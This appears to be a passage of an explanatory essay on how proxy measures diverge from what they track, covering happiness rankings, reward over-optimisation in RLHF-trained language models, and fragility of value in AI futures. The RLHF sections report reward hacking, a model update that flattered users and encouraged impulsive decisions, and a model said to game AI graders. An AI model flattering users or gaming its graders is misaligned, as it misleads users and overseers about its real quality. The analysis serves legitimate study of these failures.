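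With equal weights, Costa Rica would score higher than Finland, 7.5 to 7. Finland scores higher only when life evaluation has more than 60 per cent of the weight. Alexander considers whether a line midway between Red's and Green's would be objectively correct. He replies that this would require both qualities to have exact scales and to matter equally, but in real life we have only vague impressions of either.

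The components can be split further. Positive emotion, for example, has parts that don't always move together. Gallup's *State of the World’s Emotional Health 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide who learned or did something interesting the day before has risen by 10 percentage points since 2006, while the share who enjoyed themselves has fallen. Red and Green could therefore agree to judge happiness by positive emotion alone and still disagree about whether the world has become happier.

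### Whether "happy" simply has two meanings

Helliwell and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that "happy" has two ordinary meanings. It can describe an emotion or a judgement, as when someone is happy with their life. People seem to understand the difference, since they give quite different answers about yesterday's feelings and about life as a whole. On this view, Red and Green are answering different questions about Finland and Costa Rica, so they may not really disagree and would stop arguing once they noticed.

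This probably explains only some of the disagreement. The ladder and life satisfaction are both measures of life as a whole, yet they order more than a quarter of country pairs differently. Alexander's account explains this better, because people who agree to judge whole lives can still give different weights to money, family and health.

His account has its own weaknesses. He admits that he doesn't know how children learn words, and he offers no evidence that people's ideas of happiness differ in the way he describes. He also suggests that two people could agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never realise that they mean slightly different things. That may be true of everyday comparisons, many of which are about as easy as the millionaire and the prisoner, but when comparing countries, someone who goes by the ladder and someone who goes by purpose would disagree about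 half the time, and not only about the countries at the top.

### Using one measure as a target

These rankings show that the measures disagree, but not that optimising one of them does damage, because nobody organised life in Finland to maximise its ladder score. A government that shifted money and effort to whatever raised its ladder score might do damage, but correlations between countries can't show whether it would.

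Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, argue that governments that focus on the ladder might neglect meaning, character and relationships, because ladder scores are so closely tied to national income. They measured how strongly the ladder and life satisfaction each correlated with 11 other questions, on subjects such as health, purpose, friendships and money worries. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation in all 22 countries, though the difference ranged from only 0.03 in Israel to 0.13 in the Philippines.

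They conclude that life satisfaction should replace the ladder as the main single measure. Researchers and policymakers might then pay less attention to Sweden and more to Indonesia and the Philippines. The comparison is useful, but it depends on the other 11 questions covering the right things and deserving equal weight. Someone who thinks a good life depends mostly on money and health needn't accept the result.

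It also isn't clear why the ladder is so closely tied to national income. Lomas and colleagues cite research suggesting that the image of a ladder makes people think of power and success. But Padgett and colleagues point out that interviewers in the Global Flourishing Study reminded people of the ladder before the other questions too, so the image alone can't explain the difference in that study. They had also expected people's own money worries to be more closely related to the ladder than to life satisfaction, but in 14 of the 22 countries the reverse was true.

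Helliwell and colleagues argue that the ladder gives a more complete and stable picture than questions about yesterday. They also prefer it to an index of separate factors, because an index depends on researchers' judgement about what to include, whereas the ladder lets people judge their own lives. Many governments now track several aspects of well-being, and Helliwell and colleagues consider this a good way to find out what might improve people's lives. But they recommend life evaluations for choosing between competing proposals, so governments would still use the ladder to decide when two of those aspects conflicted.

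None of this evidence follows a government before and after it adopted a single measure as a target, so Padgett and colleagues' warning remains a prediction. A government pursuing a higher ladder score might not neglect everything else. Helliwell and colleagues find that countries with more positive emotion have higher ladder scores, even after allowing for income, health, social support and several other factors. If positive emotion improves people's view of their lives, a government that ignored it would also do worse on the ladder. But their model doesn't include meaning, which has almost no correlation with the ladder across the 22 countries, so people's sense of meaning could decline a good deal without changing their country's score.

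## Language models trained on human ratings

Governments that have organised themselves around one survey score are hard to find, but AI developers routinely optimise language models for human ratings. Researchers have also measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts:

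1. People read a post and two summaries of it, and choose the better summary.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each summary a score.
3. The developers adjust the language model so that it writes summaries with higher scores.

If the reward model gives answer A a score of r(A) and answer B a score of r(B), it predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If A scores 1 point higher than B, about 73 per cent of people should prefer A, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent should.

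A reward model gives each answer a single score, which has to cover everything that makes the answer good. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste. The model learns how to weight these from people's choices, and nobody sets the weighting directly, so it can reflect people's habits as well as their considered views.

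Moderate optimisation worked well for summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, and their models scored higher on all three than models trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The biggest gain was in coverage, partly because the models had learned to write longer summaries. Even after the researchers adjusted for length, people preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time.

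The reward model scored longer summaries slightly too highly. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time.

### How quality rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, optimising some much harder than others. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With harder optimisation, the predicted quality kept rising but people liked the summaries less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained the phrase "pls halp" and tripled question marks.

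Tracing the whole curve takes a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scored the results.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the reward model is used only to select the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

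They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which is how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.19 for the better of two answers and 5.9 for the best of a thousand.

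If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting model closely follows these formulas:

- **Best-of-n:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

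If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gain is largest when n is about 1,400 and disappears completely only when n reaches about 200 billion. The second figure is far beyond anything Gao and colleagues tried, but they chose their formula using n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict results for n up to 60,000.

Independent errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall, because they only slow the rise in quality. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better. Strong optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

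An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward can work well at first and then fail. A model gives one of three answers, with qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent. The reward is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature. If the answers score 0.2, 0.1 and 1 on that feature, their rewards are 0.62, 0.40 and 0.64. Optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by e^(strength × reward), then rescales them to add up to 1.

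| Strength | Good answer | Fair answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.513 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 86% | 10% | 4% | 0.600 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 0.619 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Reward and quality correlate at about 0.88 in the starting model because the bad answer is rare. Early on, optimisation mainly replaces the fair answer with the good one. Once the fair answer has gone, the model can raise the reward further only by giving the bad answer more often.

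### Over-optimisation in later work

Over-optimisation also occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for length didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can begin to decline before training has gone through the data once.

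The symptoms vary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes answers that become repetitive, wordy or exaggerated. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Apologising is sometimes appropriate, but a model can apologise more without becoming more useful.

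Developers can avoid over-optimising human preferences when they have something better to optimise. Lambert notes that they can check a mathematical answer or run a program against tests, and that they turn to preferences when there is no right answer. Tests can also leave things out, but an appealing presentation won't make a wrong sum pass.

### When a penalty for straying fails

Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, hoping to keep the language model close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the quality of the answers at a given divergence, though they warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

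Kwa and colleagues, whose theorem on heavy-tailed errors applies to selection, also proved that such errors can defeat the penalty. This can happen when a model makes a tiny fraction of its answers extremely overrated and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose the chance that an answer's reward is too high by more than x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. If the model changes so that they occur once in a hundred, the average reward rises by about 10 or more, but the divergence is only about 0.15, less than for picking the better of two answers. If the model instead changes so that errors above a million occur once in 100,000 answers, the average reward also rises by about 10 or more, with a divergence of about 0.0003. Users gain nothing, because practically every answer is the same as before.

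This doesn't work with light-tailed errors. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average reward by 1 through errors above 10 takes a divergence of about 5. Doing it through errors above 20 takes about 10. More extreme errors are so much rarer that using them takes more divergence.

The proof shows that these bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would probably not produce them. They also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, the best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13, while raising average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, so these results are reassuring but not conclusive.

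If the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty should keep improving the answers, yet Gao and colleagues saw them get worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, perhaps because people dislike the features that a reward model scores too highly. Capping the reward would prevent the exploitation of heavy-tailed errors, but it wouldn't help with errors that depend on quality.

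### Flattery, formatting and real work

The best-known public case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew days later. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

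This was reallocation, because OpenAI changed the model itself. It was also strong divergence, because the model became less honest as it became more agreeable. The decision to release it was selection, because OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company didn't publish an experiment separating the effect of the thumbs-up ratings from that of the other changes.

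Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows how much style can affect people's votes. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In August 2024 the leaderboard's operators published a second ranking that adjusted for length and for formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect on votes. In the adjusted ranking, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

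The adjustment adds style to the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose model A wins 60 per cent of its votes against model B, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.41 points. If A's answers are usually longer, and we estimate from all the votes that this much extra length is worth 0.5 points, A would be about 0.09 points behind at equal length and would win 48 per cent of the time.

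The models were the same in both rankings, so the difference shows only that the two measures disagree. The adjusted ranking isn't obviously the right one either, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information. But a developer who trained a model to win votes would have a reason to make its answers longer, and doing so would be reallocation.

A more recent example comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent against the standards Epoch expects of people. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors, which roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark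 results. On the real tasks, however, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 per cent.

On its own, this is another disagreement between measures. It also shows how selection can miss a large difference, since the index gave no reason to prefer either model. It doesn't show that OpenAI sacrificed practical ability for benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results can differ from performance on real work. Only one, that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, involves reallocation. The others include a preference for tasks that are easy to grade.

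In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the reviewer thezvi thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like but bad at working out what the user wanted. If training caused this pattern, it would be reallocation, but the pattern is one reviewer's impression, and the Epoch scores can't confirm it.

### Readers with different tastes

A reward model usually learns from the pooled choices of many people, who may want different answers, though we have so far treated "what people prefer" as one thing.

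Suppose three equal groups of readers like funny, sad and abstract poems respectively. Each group gives its favourite kind 9 out of 10, an inoffensive poem 6 and the other two kinds 3. When comparing two poems, readers pick the one they rate higher, or choose at random if the ratings are equal.

| Poem | Comedy lovers | Sadness lovers | Abstraction lovers | Average share of votes against the other poems |
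|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | 9 | 3 | 3 | 44% |
| Sad | 3 | 9 | 3 | 44% |
| Abstract | 3 | 3 | 9 | 44% |
| Inoffensive | 6 | 6 | 6 | 67% |

The inoffensive poem wins easily, although it is nobody's favourite. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell reached a general result of this kind by studying *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. With enough comparisons spread evenly over all the pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by their average share of votes against the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so a slight preference in a large group can outvote an urgent need in a small one.

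The inoffensive poem has the highest average rating, at 6 compared with 5 for the others, and it would be a sensible choice if every reader had to get the same poem. But a language model can write a different poem for each reader, and then everyone could have one they rate 9.

The loss grows with the strength of selection, because of regression to the mean. Suppose the pooled score and one reader's own taste are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier table of people chosen by one trait. With 10 poems to choose from, the pooled favourite is on average about 0.6 standard deviations worse for that reader than their own favourite. With 1,000 poems, the gap is about 1.3 standard deviations. The pooled favourite still gets better for the reader as the number of poems grows, so this is weak divergence.

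How much this matters depends on how much people really differ. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, two researchers judging the same pair of summaries agreed only 73 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement probably came from carelessness or close calls, and some may have reflected differences in taste. Lambert lists it as an open problem whether disagreement between raters is noise or useful information. If it is mostly noise, pooling the ratings is the right way to remove it.

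### Better data, several reward models and early stopping

An optimist could accept all of this and still see over-optimisation as an engineering problem. Developers can collect more data, use several reward models and stop before quality falls, each of which helps.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues that more data helps slowly, because the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. In the paper's theoretical model, M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of N answers with normally distributed quality is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. A small K similarly limits the gain, because it allows only mild selection.

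They tested the prediction about data using a large reward model in place of human raters, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best quality they could reach closely followed the predicted curve, even when about a third of the labels were randomly reversed. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. If the curve continues beyond 300,000 comparisons, improving by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

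Data collected during training should help more than the same amount collected at the start, because people can judge the odd answers that optimisation has begun to produce. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final quality. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight. The formula assumes that every round works equally well, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that the benefits shrink in later rounds.

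Using several reward models can limit the effect of any one model's mistakes. A developer might train five and use the lowest of their scores, so that an answer needs a high score from all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which such methods reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one of the cited papers, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) write that the methods "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. The method works when the models make different mistakes. If all five learned from the same people that longer answers are better, they will all overrate a long answer.

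Early stopping is probably the most dependable of the three, since over-optimisation usually follows a period of real improvement. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests stopping when the divergence reaches an amount proportional to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To find the right proportion, a developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality, such as Gao and colleagues' gold model or Stiennon and colleagues' new human ratings.

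These remedies mostly deal with the gap between the reward model and the ratings. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between the ratings and what people actually want, but their experiments couldn't measure it because they treated the gold model as right by definition. GPT-4o's flattery seems to have come largely from this second gap. The thumbs-up ratings were real, and collecting more would only have shown OpenAI more accurately what users enjoyed in the moment. Stopping when ratings fell wouldn't have helped either, because users in the trial seemed to like the new version.

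## Moral values pursued to the extreme

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, argued that a future shaped by almost every human value could still be nearly worthless if it lacked just one. He had in mind an AI system powerful enough to decide what happens to everything within reach, and he gave three examples:

- A mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time.
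- A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, might feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either.
- A mind that values everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible.)

Yudkowsky argues that such a system, however intelligent, wouldn't be making a mistake by its own standards. He thinks the human dislike of boredom is a quirk of how we evolved, and a mind that doesn't value variety has no reason to start. Most possible maximisers would explore only for as long as it was useful, then keep repeating the best thing they had found. He leaves most of the defence to his earlier posts, so the essay works better as a statement of the claim than as an argument for it.

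### Adding components and multiplying them

Whether one missing component of value can ruin a future depends on how the components combine. Suppose a future's value has ten components, each scored from 0 to 1. Its overall value could be the average of the scores or their product.

| Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1, one at 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
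| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

Nine perfect components largely make up for the loss of the tenth if overall value is an average, but they can't make up for it at all if it is a product. The same was true of the news feed with four components, where a proxy that left one out still reached a total of 17.3 out of a possible 20. If the feed's value were the product of its components instead of their sum, the best feed would score 625 and the proxy's choice would score 0.

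Yudkowsky thinks that only some losses would be fatal, which fits a formula that multiplies some components of value and adds others. For example, consciousness might multiply the total of everything else, while humour is one item in that total.

Many people would agree that a universe without any conscious beings has little or no value. It is harder to get agreement that endless repetition without boredom would be bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports in his 2024 essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* that some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with having it inside a machine.

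Most theories of how to value populations agree with Carlsmith's friends about repetition. The philosopher William MacAskill explains why in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. He starts with a world of varied lives, all very good but some slightly better than others. Raising everyone to the level of the best-off person would improve it. Most theories imply that this improved world is exactly as good as a world of identical copies of that person, because both have the same number of people at the same level of well-being. These theories therefore also imply that the world of copies is better than the original varied world.

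MacAskill finds this hard to believe and suggests that near-copies of an experience add less and less value, up to a limit. Suppose the first life of a given kind adds 0.5 to the value of the world, and each further copy adds half as much as the one before. A hundred copies of one life are then worth just under 1, while ten copies each of ten different lives are worth just under 10. In MacAskill's version, copies lose value much more slowly. On a view like his, endless repetition could waste nearly all of a vast future even though the values of different kinds of life are added together. Yudkowsky's boredom example can therefore hold without multiplication, but only if variety matters for its own sake.

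### Missing values and slightly wrong ones

All three of Yudkowsky's examples remove a component completely. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that we can learn little from this about smaller errors, which seem more likely in a system that learns from many examples. Image generators trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose, even though a human face without one looks badly wrong, which by Yudkowsky's reasoning makes faces fragile too.

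Grace denies that a learned concept goes wrong by losing a whole component, which is a good objection to the three examples. If one component is at 0.9 instead of 0 and the rest are at 1, even their product falls only to 0.9. This is less reassuring if every component is slightly wrong, because ten components at 0.9 have a product of 0.35.

Producing a typical face is also different from searching for the most face-like image possible. Researchers who search for the image that a classifier scores most highly often get a pattern that no person would recognise. Reward models also learn from many examples, and optimising hard against one still made summaries worse. Grace's objection gives some reason to expect learned values to be about right in ordinary cases, but a strong optimiser might not stay within those cases.

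Carlsmith quotes a broader claim that Yudkowsky makes elsewhere. Yudkowsky expects that if we had an exact definition of worthwhile happiness and began to change it at random, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. This would answer Grace if it were true, but Carlsmith knows of no airtight argument for it.

### How narrow the target is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask what proportion of possible futures would be close to the best. They assign extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things could go. A future is "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5. They set these values by comparing gambles, so a future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

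Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are happy and free, war has ended and nature has recovered. This sounds mostly great, but Moorhouse and MacAskill list many ways in which it could fall far short:

- Its people might own digital minds and treat them as tools, when those minds have moral claims of their own.
- They might fill the world with machines that feel bliss, when knowledge and friendship also matter. If only bliss matters, they might make the opposite mistake.
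- They might stay in one solar system when they could have settled billions of galaxies.

The people living there might not notice. There may also be no safe choice, because any decision about digital minds or space will be a disaster according to some reasonable moral view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future is something like a product of independent factors. Their toy model has five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best future in a thousand scores about 0.48, while the average future scores only 0.03. A future that beats three quarters of the others scores 0.034.

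We can see how much multiplying matters by working out, under different formulas, how many futures are worth at least half as much as the best one in a thousand.

| How the five factors combine | Futures worth at least half as much as the best in a thousand |
|---|---|
| Average | 69% |
| Fifth root of the product | 41% |
| Product | 1.6% |

The product and its fifth root rank all possible futures in the same order, and both give 0 if any factor is 0. They differ only in how much better they make one future than another, which on Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition means they differ in which gambles are worth taking. So two people could rank all futures the same way and still disagree about whether the target is narrow. Someone who would refuse to stake a good future on a coin toss has reason to prefer the fifth root, or an even more concave function.

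The figure of 1.6 per cent for the product holds if the five factors are independent. If they always rose and fell together, about 13 per cent of futures would pass the test. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also make better decisions about space, so the true figure may lie in between.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't rely on the toy model. They sort moral views by how value grows with resources. On a *linear* view, using twice the resources equally well produces twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, a civilisation would also have to find the best use for its resources, and they expect the very best uses to be far better than almost all others.

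Other views put a limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, then humanity's share is so small that value is still roughly linear in what humanity does. If it applies only to humanity's contribution, a lot depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), so that one unit is worth half the maximum of 1, and bad things count equally in the other direction.

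| | 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 5 units of good, none bad |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the bad from the good, then apply the formula | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Apply the formula to each, then subtract | 0.41 | 0.83 |

With the second method, one unit of bad keeps a future below 0.5 however much good it contains. If a unit is one star system's worth, a single miserable star system among all the galaxies within reach rules out a mostly great future.

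The first method is more forgiving, but it has an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, the total is 0, and adding one happy star system raises it to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the forgiving views are few and not very plausible, so the target is probably narrow.

They admit this conclusion isn't intuitive. It means that a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. People who are sure they would take the guarantee can reasonably treat this as evidence against the theories.

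Even if the target is narrow in this sense, a future that misses it can still be good. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren. Our own world without its pain and harm might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. The common-sense utopia is very good but could have been much better, whereas Yudkowsky's futures are dull and pointless.

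### Surviving and flourishing

One product in this debate is hard to dispute. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, splits the expected value of the long-term future into two factors:

expected value ≈ S × F

S is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe that would leave the future with almost no value. F, for "flourishing", is how good we should expect the future to be if humanity avoids one. We multiply the two to get the expected value of the future, because a future with such a catastrophe is worth about 0 by definition.

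Suppose S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, so the expected value is 0.08. Adding one percentage point to S raises it to 0.081, while adding one point to F raises it to 0.088, eight times the gain. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) also compares solving each problem completely. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 100 per cent and add 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise F to 100 per cent and add 0.72.

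The supplement cites "the tails come apart" as a reason not to maximise S alone. If there are many possible plans and S and F aren't perfectly correlated, the plan with the highest S is unlikely to have the highest S × F. This is sound, but it is an equally good reason not to maximise F alone. The case for working on F comes from the estimates of S and F. If S were 10 per cent and F were 80 per cent, the case for working on survival would be just as strong by the same arithmetic.

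Another part of the supplement shows how working on one factor can reveal something about the other. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The expected value of F is then 10 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly run, because a badly run world is much more likely to face one. The expected value of F falls to 1.9 per cent, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what the original estimate implied.

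These figures are only illustrations. MacAskill and his co-author guess that poor flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk of catastrophe and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on. They conclude only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

### Where moral theories part

Many of the disasters on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list come from disagreements that make little difference today. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who also values knowledge will both support schools and hospitals. Scott Alexander made a similar point about morality in his essay comparing happiness in different countries.

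Most moral views agree on ordinary cases. Utilitarians think giving to charity is good because it increases well-being, religious people because God wants it, and others because it follows from moral rules. They all condemn stealing from the poor. Alexander thinks they agree because every moral view has learned from the same familiar examples.

He then imagines the followers of each view controlling the universe. Utilitarians would fill it with rats on heroin. Religious believers would have everyone sing songs of praise in giant cubes of semi-precious stone. People who follow moral rules would all have to become libertarians. These are caricatures, and the last is the least convincing. A rule against theft forbids an action, so people can follow it perfectly without reorganising the universe.

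Alexander compares the situation to the trains around San Francisco. From Balboa Park to West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all follow the same route. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, which are far apart.

The disagreement can also exist within one person. Alexander wants to follow all the moral theories at once, which is easy until their conclusions diverge. After that, the outcome favoured by any one theory seems repugnant to him because it is so far from those favoured by the others. Even people who hold the same theory can disagree. If creating and destroying people became easy, some utilitarians would want to create as many happy people as possible, and others would want there to be no people at all.

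Alexander doubts that "tails coming apart" is the right description of how moral values diverge when pursued to the extreme. People with an exceptionally strong grip still have fairly strong arms, but a religious believer would see a universe full of blissful rats as an abomination rather than the second-best outcome.

Alexander's examples show strong divergence, whereas the comparison with height and basketball predicts only weak divergence. This is partly because the examples involve someone who controls all the matter in the universe and is reallocating it. The same atoms can't be both a rat and a singer, so moral views that rarely conflict over a donation to charity conflict over how to use that matter.

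Competition explains why the believers would get nothing they want, but they would be horrified only if they also counted what the utilitarians produce as bad in itself. In the catalogue of video games, disagreement had a limit because nobody counted good graphics as a fault. Disagreement between moral views has no such limit when something valued under one view has negative weight under another.

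Alexander says this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on what people mean by it. Someone who believes in objective moral facts can do whatever is right, provided they can find out what that is.

### Other people as paperclip maximisers

People who worry about AI often imagine a *paperclip maximiser*, a system that turns everything into paperclips because it cares about nothing else. Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply to other humans.

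The best formal case he has seen for the fragility of value is extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values might agree about familiar options but disagree across the much larger range that an extremely powerful optimiser searches. If they do, the option that scores highest on one set is no better by the other set than an option picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing, so the result is about as bad as a world turned into paperclips.

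This argument applies to people as well as AI. Suppose two people each became all-powerful, turned their values into a consistent ranking and rearranged the universe to rank as high as possible. If small differences in values are disastrous, each might be a paperclip maximiser from the other's point of view. This could be true of two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, or of one person before and after reading a book or falling in love.

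The argument fails for humans if enough reflection would lead them all to nearly the same values. Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has defended. He also points out that the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to end up with strange values apply to people. Human minds are also messy and full of conflicting impulses, and if there are no moral facts, nothing corrects a person whose reflection leads to strange values.

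Carlsmith thinks that many humans, even with that much power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He also considers several steps in the argument questionable, and he doesn't conclude that we should trust only ourselves. If he is right about those humans, small differences in values aren't always disastrous. Anyone who says that an AI's values must be exactly right would have to explain why differences between its values and ours are worse than differences between people's values.

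His main conclusion is that the imagined disaster happens because one agent has the power to optimise everything, which would be frightening whoever the agent was. People with different values manage to live together partly because none of them has that much control. But spreading power around isn't enough if everyone who has it wants something worthless, such as paperclips, so agents with good values need at least enough power to protect those values.

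In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill are less optimistic about human agreement. They argue that the preferences humans share are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. Even two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect such agreement if there are no moral facts.

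Moorhouse and MacAskill deny that this means people should seize as much power as possible. Suppose someone has a billionth of the world's power and, with a lifetime's effort, increases it a hundredfold. By their own standards, they have gained about a ten-millionth of what they would get by controlling everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person could do more good in a world where people's values converge, by making survival more likely or the future better. They therefore recommend acting mainly as if we live in that world. This recommendation depends on their guesses about how much one person can achieve, and they acknowledge that it wouldn't hold for someone who could multiply their power enormously.

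### Whether values are something to maximise

Carlsmith's thought experiment turns a person's values into a single ranking and then searches for whatever comes top. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in several 2022 essays that having values is different from doing such a search. A boy who values working hard at school will work hard, but a boy who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard will look for the plan she would rate most highly, which might be a way of fooling her. The first boy doesn't need a perfect definition of hard work, because he isn't looking for loopholes in one.

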